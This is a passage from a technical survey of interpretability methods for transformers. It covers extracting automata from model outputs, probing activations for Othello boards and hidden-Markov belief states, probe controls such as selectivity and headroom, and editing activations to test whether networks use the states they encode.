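The algorithm stops when its automaton correctly labels every sampled string, so it does not need equivalence queries. With enough samples, the automaton is very likely to be right about most strings the model generates, and the running time grows polynomially with the number of states. The guarantee assumes that a finite automaton can describe the language the model generates, and it allows errors on strings the model rarely produces.

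Bhattamishra and colleagues tested the algorithm on transformers trained on 11 languages, whose smallest automata have between 2 and 86 states. The languages were six of the Tomita grammars, Parity (bit strings with an odd number of 1s) and four languages of balanced brackets with limited nesting. For the bracket languages, the algorithm recovered the correct automaton from about 100 strings or fewer. In a comparison that included three of these bracket languages, ordinary L* without the next-symbol labels failed even with 1,000 strings.

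The result for Parity was more surprising, because all 1,000 strings sampled from the transformer were correct, yet in ten seconds the algorithm extracted an automaton with 26 states instead of the correct two. The researchers combined this automaton with the correct one to list 1,000 strings on which the two disagreed, which took another 16 seconds. They then checked these strings against the transformer and found that 987 were real errors. One was a string with two 1s separated by nine 0s, which the transformer's generated language included although the number of 1s is even.

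Tomita-5 is the language of bit strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and its correct automaton has four states. The algorithm extracted an automaton with 28 states from an imperfectly trained transformer. One of the errors was a string with 13 of each symbol. The researchers had not intended to train a faulty model, and again every string they sampled from it was correct. Further training removed the errors for Tomita-5.

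The extra states cannot be artefacts of the algorithm, which adds a state only after finding a suffix that the model treats differently. But a small automaton is weaker evidence that a model is correct. With 10 or 100 sampled strings, every run on Parity returned the correct two-state automaton and missed the transformer's errors. Even with 1,000 strings, three of the ten runs found no errors.

### How far extraction reaches

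Bhattamishra and colleagues also tried the algorithm on two general-purpose language models from Meta, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which process text as bytes. They described a simple language in the prompt, gave examples, and restricted the output to the symbols of that language and a line break. Across five languages, the extracted automata labeled 94% to 100% of new strings from the models without error.

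The researchers could then compare the two models without knowing the true rules, by listing strings on which their automata disagreed. For a language of balanced brackets, they checked the first 50 such strings against the rules, and the smaller model was wrong on every one. It often allowed a string to end with brackets still open.

The truncation rule can change the result, as it can in other tests of a generated language. For strings that repeat "10", the automaton extracted from the smaller model disagreed with the correct one on two strings when top-p was 0.9 and on more than 500 when top-p was 0.95.

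The main obstacle is the number of states. When the researchers added a second type of bracket, the algorithm found more than 1,000 states without reaching an automaton that fitted its samples. Poorly trained transformers caused the same problem, and some runs had not finished after a day. The number of queries grows with the product of the number of access words, the number of test words and the vocabulary size, and ordinary language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. The taxi process, with about 21 million states, is also far too large for this method.

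*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes a theoretical way to extract automata from larger models. It formally reduces transformers of the kind used in language models to weighted automata, whose transitions carry numbers as well as symbols. But the resources required grow exponentially with one of the construction's parameters, so the reduction is not yet a practical way to verify a language model.

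## Reading the state from the model's activations

Othello has far too many board positions for a tester to extract an automaton from a model's outputs. But a tester with access to the model's activations can train a probe, a small separate model, to predict what is on each square from those activations.

### Training and scoring a probe

A transformer computes a vector of numbers for each token in the prefix, and every layer updates this vector. The Othello networks that Li and colleagues trained have eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers. To test whether the vector after a given layer encodes the board, they ran a network on many games and recorded the vector after each move, along with the true contents of each square (black, white or empty). They trained probes on 80% of these pairs, keeping the network's weights fixed, and measured the probes' error rate on the other 20%.

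A linear probe gives a square three scores, one for each possible content. Each score is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(x) = softmax(Wx),

where x is the vector and W contains 1,536 weights. The training program adjusts W to reduce the cross-entropy loss, with the true content of the square as the target. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer:

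p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe compute combinations such as "A or B but not both", which no weighted sum can express.

### Black, white and empty

When a new disc in Othello traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, the trapped discs flip to that colour. The network receives only a list of the squares where the players placed discs. This list directly shows which squares are empty, but a disc's colour depends on every flip since it was placed.

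About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that always answered "empty" would have an error rate of 47%. Li and colleagues compared this with probes on an untrained network, which has random weights, and on their two trained networks. The ranges cover all eight layers:

| Network | Linear probe errors | Nonlinear probe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
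| Trained on tournament games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

The probes beat the 47% baseline even on the untrained network, because random weights scramble the list of moves without erasing it. Training the network made the nonlinear probes much more accurate but barely helped the linear ones. For the network trained on random games, the nonlinear error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the last, possibly because the last layer only has to supply the next move. Across 100 repeats of the probe training, the error rates varied by about 0.1 percentage points or less.

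Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a nonlinear form.

### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board accurately once they changed the labels. In the network trained on random games, a linear probe for black, white and empty got at most 75.0% of squares right at any layer. They then labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. With these labels, a linear probe reached 90.9% at the earliest layer and 99.6% at the best one, slightly above the 98.7% of the best nonlinear probe with the old labels.

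Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m and t have the same sign. Suppose a linear probe computes am + bt. For black discs, the result is either a + b or −a − b, and these average zero. For white discs, it is either a − b or b − a, which also average zero. No choice of a and b can therefore put both black results above both white ones. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, so the earlier probes could have computed the colours from two features that the network encodes linearly.

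The new labels also suit the task because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players once "mine" and "yours" replace the colours. The network can therefore use the same weights on every turn. Nanda and colleagues found further signs of this labelling in the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Some heads attended only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves.

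Their figure for an untrained network, 34% to 37%, is a poor baseline. A probe that always answered "empty" would do better, and Li and colleagues' linear probes reached 71% to 73% on an untrained network. A more useful comparison is the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got without using activations, by choosing the most common content of each square at each point in the game.

Linear probes also recovered other facts from the activations. One identified whether a square was empty with 98.9% accuracy, using activations from just after the first set of attention heads. Another identified which discs had just flipped. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 75% at the earliest layer to 97% at the sixth.

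The board recovered by the probe was less accurate towards the end of games. To find which layer computed the legal moves, the researchers applied the network's final output step to earlier layers. From about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. This became more common as the game went on, possibly because most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network can find them with a simpler rule. A probe can therefore find a nearly complete board in a network that does not need all of it for every move.

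### Other networks

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also describes a linear representation of the board in smaller Othello networks, including one with a single layer. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends this result to networks trained on variants of the rules.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's, rather than probing for the board, and measured the cosine similarity between the two after mapping. The average similarity, for which 100% means the same direction, ranged from 69% to 97% across pairs of models.

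Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence of a world model than the earlier probes. However, two networks could also match closely if they stored the list of moves in similar ways without computing the board. High similarity also doesn't require an accurate board. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games, which had not learned the rules well. Bart and Mistral had the highest similarity, 97%, but made illegal moves 32% and 34% of the time after training on that many random games.

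### From decodable to represented

A state is decodable if some probe can predict it accurately from the activations. Researchers usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that the network learned to compute the state and represents it. The argument needs four premises:

1. The probe predicts the state accurately on examples outside its training data.
2. The probe reads the state from the activations and does not work it out or memorise it.
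3. Neither the raw input nor an untrained network yields the state as easily.
4. The labels match a distinction in the network's own encoding, and do not merely correlate with one.

Even when the state can be read from the activations, the network may not use it, and Balogh and Jelasity's chess models seemed not to. Li et al. and Nanda et al. therefore also edited the encoded Othello board to see whether the model's moves changed.

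Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the distinction between reading a state and working it out. A network computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain more information about anything than the input does. In symbols, if T is the state, S the input and R the activations, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The list of moves determines an Othello board completely. A powerful enough probe could therefore get every square right from the moves alone, or from an untrained network that gives each list of moves a different vector. On this view, the best probe is simply the most accurate one, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of the information present.

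This is a sound objection to the claim that a probe shows that activations "contain" the board. A probe can still support a claim about how easily the board can be extracted, but Pimentel and colleagues point out that researchers need to define "easily". One definition is that a linear probe can extract it. This is partly justified because the next layer of the network begins by taking weighted sums of the same activations, so any feature that a linear probe can read is also readily available to the network.

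### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test of how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language network, and trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every distinct word a random label, the same wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Random labels have no linguistic structure, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

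| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise most of an arbitrary dictionary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas dropout, a common method of preventing overfitting, did not reliably help.

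Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the network was untrained, which should not happen if the random task measures only the probe's capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang also found that selectivity varied between layers of ELMo. The first layer gave slightly better accuracy on parts of speech than the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4. They suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This accounts for the effort of learning the probe as well as its final accuracy.

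Most Othello positions beyond the opening never recur the way words do in new sentences, so a random label for each position would give the probe nothing to apply to new games. A control for games has to keep some simpler regularity and remove the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control of this kind for probes that predict success or failure from language models' activations. Success rates varied with the position in the text, so a probe could score well from text position alone. The researchers shuffled the labels among examples at the same text position and trained new probes on them, which kept the success rate at each position the same. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes scored higher than these controls by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In Othello,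 a tester could similarly shuffle the boards among games at the same move number. A probe could then learn how full the board usually is at that point, but not which player holds a square in a particular game.

### The raw input

The comparison with the untrained network rules out one explanation of the Othello results, that a nonlinear probe can compute the board from any scrambled list of moves. But training may only have made the list easier for the probe to decode. For example, a trained network might record who played on each square and ignore the flips, and a probe would still get many squares right.

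Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far such a record would go. Garg's method compares a probe with two reference scores. The floor is the best score that a set of classifiers achieves from a simple description of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the best score possible from the complete input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the probe's share of it is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

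For Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg's most detailed floor used the move number, the square, and who had played there and when, but left out all flips. This was enough to get about 80% of squares right:

| Labels | Probe | Floor | Probe score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
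| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for black and white did worse than a program that never flips a disc, so its 74% accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovered nearly all of the headroom, which is good evidence that the network computes them. Garg trained the nonlinear probe on far fewer positions than Li and colleagues used, so its 0.45 share of the headroom is probably too low. At Li and colleagues' error rate of 1.7%, the share would be about 0.9.

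The result depends on the choice of floor. If the floor uses only the move number and the square, it drops to 0.62, and the linear black-and-white probe recovers 33% of the headroom instead of scoring below the floor. A floor that included a rough rule for flips would be higher than 0.80 and would reduce every probe's share of the headroom. The five-position walk has no headroom, because counting the moves already gives the position.

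The same control changes the interpretation of some results on language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had used linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from Llama 2's activations when it read their names. Garg compared the probes' R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains, with the R² of predictions from the spelling of the names. For places around the world, spelling gave 0.61 and the probe on the largest model 0.91. For places in New York City, the scores were 0.33 and 0.36, a difference too small to indicate a map of the city. Pimentel and colleagues had found a similar problem with parts of speech. They estimated how much information the activations of BERT, another language model, give about a word's part of speech. This estimate was higher than the one for the word's identity in only five of eleven languages.

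### Choosing the description of the state

A probe can only find a state that the tester has described in advance. The Myhill-Nerode theorem determines which prefixes lead to the same state, but not how to represent that state in numbers. Labelling a board by colour gives the same information as labelling it "mine" and "yours", once you know whose turn it is. Yet a linear probe gets 75% of squares right with the colour labels and over 99% with "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

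In their example from physics, a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its activations equals the square of the distance between them. A linear probe for distance would fit poorly, while one for squared distance would fit perfectly. Whether the network represents distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly depends on which quantity the researcher considers natural. Newton's law uses the square, so squared distance may be more natural for the network.

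The failure of one probe is therefore weak evidence that a network does not represent the state. But a tester who keeps trying new descriptions of the state until one works may find labels that are just easier to predict. Comparing the floors helps to check for this. Changing the Othello labels to "mine" and "theirs" raised the floor only from 0.80 to 0.81, while the linear probe's score rose from 0.74 to 0.99, so easier labels cannot explain the improvement. Garg recommends choosing the state and the floor before looking at any probe scores.

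### When the state is uncertain

In Othello, the complete list of moves determines the board. In some other processes, even an ideal observer can't be sure of the state, and the best a network can do is encode how probable each state is. The highest score a probe can reach is then below 1, and it can vary between datasets.

Garg demonstrated this with transformers trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. Combining them well requires inferring how much the true effects differ between studies, which the input does not include. When the studies became noisier, a probe's R² for a quantity that depends on this variation fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, which could explain the drop without the network representing the quantity any less well. The probe's share of the headroom stayed about the same, at 0.78 before the change and 0.82 after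 it.

The usual mathematical description of such a process is a hidden Markov model. It has a set of hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, or stays where it is. For each token x, the model specifies

T_x(i, j) = the probability of emitting x and moving to state j, starting from state i.

An observer sees the tokens but not the states. The observer's belief state η is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. After the token x, the new belief state is

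η′(j) = Σᵢ η(i) T_x(i, j) / Σᵢ Σₖ η(i) T_x(i, k).

The top of the fraction adds up the probabilities of every way to emit x and arrive in state j. The bottom is the total probability of x, so dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one. (A DFA with a known start is the special case in which one state always has probability 1.)

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the update with a process called Zero-One-Random, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. State S0 always emits 0 and leads to S1, S1 always emits 1 and leads to SR, and SR emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads back to S0.

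Suppose an observer starts with no information about the state, so each of the three states has probability 1/3, and then sees a 1. S0 cannot have emitted it. S1 would have emitted it with certainty, which contributes 1/3 to the probability of now being in SR. SR would have emitted it half of the time, which contributes 1/6 to the probability of now being in S0. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives beliefs of 1/3 for S0, 0 for S1 and 2/3 for SR. The next token is therefore 0 with probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

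The same calculation gives the beliefs after other short sequences:

| Tokens seen | S0 | S1 | SR | Next token is 0 | Token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

After either 10 or 01, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the beliefs differ, and so do the predictions for the token after that. A network that encoded only its next-token prediction would represent the two prefixes identically. Predicting later tokens well requires distinguishing them, but a transformer can reread the prefix, so it might not store the distinction. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained transformers store it.

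### Finding belief states in transformers

Three probabilities that add up to one define a point in a triangle, with a corner for certainty about each state. Shai and colleagues plotted all the belief states of a process in this way and looked for the same arrangement of points in a network's activations. Their probe was a linear regression that predicted the belief state b from the activations a:

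b ≈ Wa + c.

Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each state has a 90% chance of persisting at each step and emits its own most likely token 77% of the time. No token identifies the state with certainty, so the beliefs keep shifting with each new token. The possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 64-number vectors to predict the next token. Using the regression, they found a close copy of the fractal in its final layer.

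Several controls support this result. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did. The fit was almost as good when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the input sequences and tested it on the other 80%. They also shuffled the belief states among the sequences, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection with the inputs. The regression then placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the regression cannot produce the fractal from arbitrary activations.

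In Mess3, the next-token probabilities are weighted sums of the three beliefs, and an observer can reverse the calculation to recover the beliefs exactly. Any network that predicts the next token well must therefore compute something equivalent to the beliefs, so Mess3 does not show that the network encodes more than its next-token prediction.

The second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. No single layer of the trained network encoded the beliefs well, but a regression on the activations of all layers together recovered them well. Across pairs of belief states, distances in the network's encoding closely matched the true distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched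 the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

This is good evidence that the network keeps distinctions it does not need for predicting the next token. It is weaker evidence that the activations mainly encode beliefs, because the researchers fitted the regression to the beliefs and not to the next-token predictions, and because combining the layers gave the regression more inputs.

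Good prediction does not require a linear encoding of beliefs either, although training tends to produce one. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, which predicts RRXOR perfectly without a linear encoding. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the same geometry in both recurrent networks and transformers, and interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs.

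### Larger models and more natural text

The processes in these experiments had at most five hidden states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that a complete belief state for a realistic board game would need more numbers than the network's vectors contain. If a board has 64 squares and each can have three possible contents, a distribution over whole boards has 3⁶⁴ − 1 independent probabilities, or more than 10³⁰. Separate distributions for each square need only 128 in total, which fit into the Othello network's 512 numbers. The Othello probes read the board as these separate distributions.

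Networks may break up uncertain states in a similar way. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) summarises a 2026 follow-up in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on data from several hidden processes at once. The networks kept a separate belief state for each process, in nearly perpendicular directions.

Jerpelea tested whether belief states also appear when the hidden process only slightly influences ordinary-looking text. Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google with 2 billion parameters, generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. At every token, Jerpelea added one of eight directions to the model's activations, which slightly changed its choice of words. The directions corresponded to unrelated features of text, and Jerpelea arranged them in a ring. At each token, the active direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise switched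 to one of its two neighbours.

A new transformer with 110 million parameters then learned to predict this text. It had no access to Gemma or to the hidden variable. Jerpelea calculated the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew Gemma's exact probabilities and the rules of the ring, then trained a linear probe to predict those beliefs from the new transformer's activations. The probe reached an R² of 0.49 at the best layer. The state it rated most probable was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing.

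A control network was trained on text in which the hidden variable could jump to any of the other seven directions. On the original documents, a probe on this network reached an R² of 0.41 and was correct 52% of the time. Most of the main network's score therefore seems to come from recognising which feature is active in the recent text, and only about 0.08 from having learned which switches are possible. Before the first switch in each document, where the ring structure cannot help, the two networks scored the same.

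Jerpelea also looked for the ring in the activations by averaging them for each of the eight hidden states. The averages formed a clear ring in the right order, but this was partly an artefact. Just after a switch, the activations may still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour on the ring, so neighbouring averages become more alike. When Jerpelea used only tokens before the first switch, the ring was no longer visible in the two directions of greatest variation. A search across all directions still found a circle, which accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages. The true order fitted this network best out of the 2,520 possible orders of eight states around a circle, but ranked near the middle in two control networks.

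## Changing the represented state to see whether the model uses it

A probe may be able to read the board from an Othello network's activations even if the network never uses that board to choose a move. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can stay readable after the last computation that used it. To test whether the network uses the board, researchers edit the activations until the probe reads a different board, then check whether the predicted moves change to those legal on the new board.

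### Editing one square

Li and colleagues ran this test as follows:

1. They gave the network a partial game, which leads to a board B.
2. They chose a disc and defined a new board B′, which differs from B only in the colour of that disc.
3. They stopped the network partway through its layers and adjusted the vector for the latest move until the nonlinear probe read B′.
4. They ran the next layer, adjusted its output in the same way, and continued to the last layer.
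5. If N moves are legal on B′, they compared the network's N most probable moves with the legal ones, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included.

The adjustment uses gradient descent, as training does, but changes the activations and leaves the weights alone:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where x is the vector, p(x) is the probe's reading, L is the cross-entropy loss between that reading and B′, and α sets the size of each step. The formula contains no information about which moves should follow. If the right moves appear, the network's remaining layers must have worked them out.

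Across 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network judged against the new board. Each missed legal move is matched by an illegal one, so a position with any errors has at least two. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the edited network's moves were all correct in at least 94% of positions.

The best results came from editing the last five of the eight layers. Editing a single layer had only some effect, because later layers also take in information from earlier moves, which the edit does not change. In one example, the researchers changed a disc's colour at the fifth layer, but the probe's output showed the old colour again one layer later. The new colour lasted only after they repeated the edit. Starting too early also worked badly, because the first layers do not yet encode the board reliably. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare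 the board to scratch paper that several layers both write on and read from. Controlling it may therefore require edits at several layers, even though one layer may be enough to read it.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to find out which squares a predicted move depends on. They changed each disc in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with the largest effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on tournament games, as we would expect if that network predicts good moves.

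### Adding a direction

With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe gives each possible content of a square its own direction among the activations. Nanda and colleagues could therefore replace gradient descent with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αd.

Adding the "mine" direction d for a square, to turn the opponent's disc there into the player's own, gave 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit. This method is less likely to succeed by accident than gradient descent because the probe fixes the direction in advance. Gradient descent can search all 512 dimensions for a change that alters the probe's reading.

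The "empty" direction erased discs about as well. Subtracting the "just flipped" direction from discs that had just changed colour reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. After move 30, legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, but edits still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. The network therefore still uses the board late in the game, even if it also has a shortcut.

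### Late layers and small networks

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* describes a test in which the researchers edited one layer at a time. They took positions with two possible next moves, gave the network one move, and edited its activations to match the board after the other. They checked how closely the network's output resembled its normal output after that other move. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two layers, although a linear probe there classified 99.5% of squares correctly.

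An experiment by Brodjian and colleagues suggests why it matters which layer is edited. When they stopped the last two layers of their own eight-layer Othello network from accessing earlier moves, the loss rose by only 0.013. When they did this from the fifth layer onwards, it rose by more than 0.25. The network seems to have assembled the board by about the fifth layer and to use the remaining layers to work out moves from it, so a later edit changes a board that the network has already used.

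Edits also failed in networks with a single layer. The smallest still chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could recover much of the board. The researchers conclude that shallow networks do not use the board they encode. However, the only layer in such a network is also its last, so the edit may have come too late. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer responded to edits much as the eight-layer network did.

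### Several games in one network

*MetaOthello* extends these tests to networks that each learned two games. One variant, NoMidFlip, has the same rule for legal moves as standard Othello but flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Another, DelFlank, allows a move next to any of the player's own discs and removes trapped discs. The third, Iago, is standard Othello with the tokens reassigned to different squares.

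For the variants with changed rules, the researchers trained a separate probe on each game and used one game's probe to edit the represented board in the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe, even for standard Othello and DelFlank, whose probe directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67. The network therefore seems to use largely the same board representation for both games.

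The standard and Iago probes looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03, no higher than for random directions. After the researchers fitted a rotation to align the two sets of directions, the similarity rose to 0.98. The baseline for that figure is about 0.68, the similarity that random directions reach after the same fitting.

In a stronger test, the researchers fitted a single rotation to activations from all layers. They then gave the network standard games, rotated its activations at one layer, and scored the output as predictions for Iago. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing evenly among all moves, the score was −2.9 without the rotation and close to 1 with it, at every layer except the last. The later layers could therefore continue an Iago game from a board the network had computed from standard tokens.

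Sharing one representation is a problem when the same moves are legal in standard Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The researchers traced the choice between the rules to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers. Before any edit, 48% of the probability on moves legal in only one of the games went to moves legal in standard Othello. Editing these components raised that share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction of the edit, while a control edit to another part of the fifth layer had no effect. Disabling the components reduced the total probability of legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but made moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundred times more likely.

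The network with DelFlank handled ambiguous games differently. Random DelFlank games almost never remain legal in standard Othello for more than 12 moves, so after that point tracking a DelFlank board would rarely help the network predict moves. On longer sequences that were legal in both games, the DelFlank probe's accuracy fell to about 67%, while the standard probe's stayed at about 99%. Editing the second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%.

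### Measuring whether an edit has the right effect

An edit can change a model's predictions without making them match the edited state. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) shifted the activations of IRIS, a transformer that predicts frames of Atari games, along directions that encode the positions of the ball and paddle in Breakout. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97, so the predictions are sensitive to these directions. But Zhang measured only the size of the change, which does not show that the predicted ball moved to the right place. A large enough shift in a random direction might also change the predictions.

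Brodjian and colleagues compare an edited prediction with what a simulator produces when they make the same change to its state. They use three scores:

Probe Skill = 1 − (probe's loss) / (loss of a guess that ignores the network)

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

Edit Fidelity = 1 − (error with the edit) / (error without it).

Here d_old and d_new are the distances from the prediction to the correct outputs for the original and edited states, measured only where those outputs differ. The Edit Index runs from −1, when the prediction matches the output for the original state, to +1, when it matches the output for the edited state. Edit Fidelity covers the whole output, so it penalises an edit that fixes one part and spoils the rest. The researchers count an edit as successful if its Edit Index is at least 0.4 and its Edit Fidelity is at least 0.25.

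They tested three editing methods, each fitted to pairs of simulator states and activations. None used the outputs that the edits should produce.

- The pseudoinverse edit makes the smallest change that moves a linear probe's reading to the target state. The researchers also tried larger and smaller multiples of this change.
- The gradient edit follows Li and colleagues' method, with 100 steps and repeated edits at later layers.
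- The inverse map is a small network trained in the opposite direction to a probe. It takes a simulator state, predicts the activations that go with it, and overwrites the network's own vector at a single layer.

### Simpler rules, harder edits

Brodjian and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on four versions of Othello. The versions use either the standard placement rule or a simpler one that allows a disc next to any disc of the player's own colour, and each of these comes with and without flipping. The edits changed the colour of one disc after 20 moves:

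| Placement | Flipping | Probe Skill, raw moves | Probe Skill, trained network | Pseudoinverse index | Gradient index | Inverse map index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent | yes | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent | no | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Editability tends to be lower where Probe Skill is higher. In the last row, the most extreme case, a linear probe reads the board perfectly even from an untrained network, yet every edit fails. Without flipping, standard placement fills the same checkerboard pattern in every game, so a disc's square determines its colour, and both the probe and the network need only the list of occupied squares. No disc in the training data ever has the other colour for its square, so there's no reason to expect the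 network to have learned what would happen if one did.

The version with adjacent placement and no flipping is more puzzling, because its legal moves do depend on colour. The researchers fitted another inverse map using only activations from move 20, where they made the edits, and it succeeded, with an index of +0.86. It also worked after nearby even-numbered moves but failed after odd-numbered ones, when the other player is to move. So the network does use the colours, but the original inverse map, fitted to all moves together, couldn't control them.

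### Moving discs in Rayworld

The group's second environment, Rayworld, is the simulated plane with two moving discs. Each picture is a row of brightness values, one for each ray that an observer casts into the scene, and the network predicts the next row. An edit moves one disc to a new position. Some tests describe that position with coordinates. Others use bins, which group together positions that look the same to the observer:

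| Rays | Position given as | Pseudoinverse index | Gradient index | Inverse map index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | coordinates | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| 8 | coordinates | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |
| 8 | bins | +0.38 | +0.46 | +0.87 |
| 5 | coordinates | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |
| 5 | bins | +0.51 | +0.60 | +0.91 |

With 128 rays, a linear probe recovers the coordinates and velocities with a skill of 0.87. The pseudoinverse edit can make this probe's output match the new position exactly, but the disc in the predicted picture does not move there. The inverse map produces the right picture with the same network, so editing the activations can work, but not along the directions that the probes found.

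The inverse map's success does not show that the network works with coordinates. When the researchers passed each layer's activations directly to the network's output step, a rough version of the next picture appeared by the third layer and most of it by the fifth. The inverse map begins to work well at about the same depth. Brodjian and colleagues conclude that the map writes a partly drawn picture rather than a pair of positions. The map may therefore do some of the computation itself, as a powerful probe can. A separate network of the same size, trained to draw the next picture from the simulator's state, reached an index of +0.61 by itself.

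Simple memorisation does not explain the inverse map's index of +0.59, because averaging the activations from the ten most similar training states gave an index of only +0.33.

With eight rays, training with changing viewpoints made the pseudoinverse edit successful and raised the gradient edit's index from −0.07 to +0.42. With 128 rays, it improved both edits, but their indices stayed at or below +0.20.

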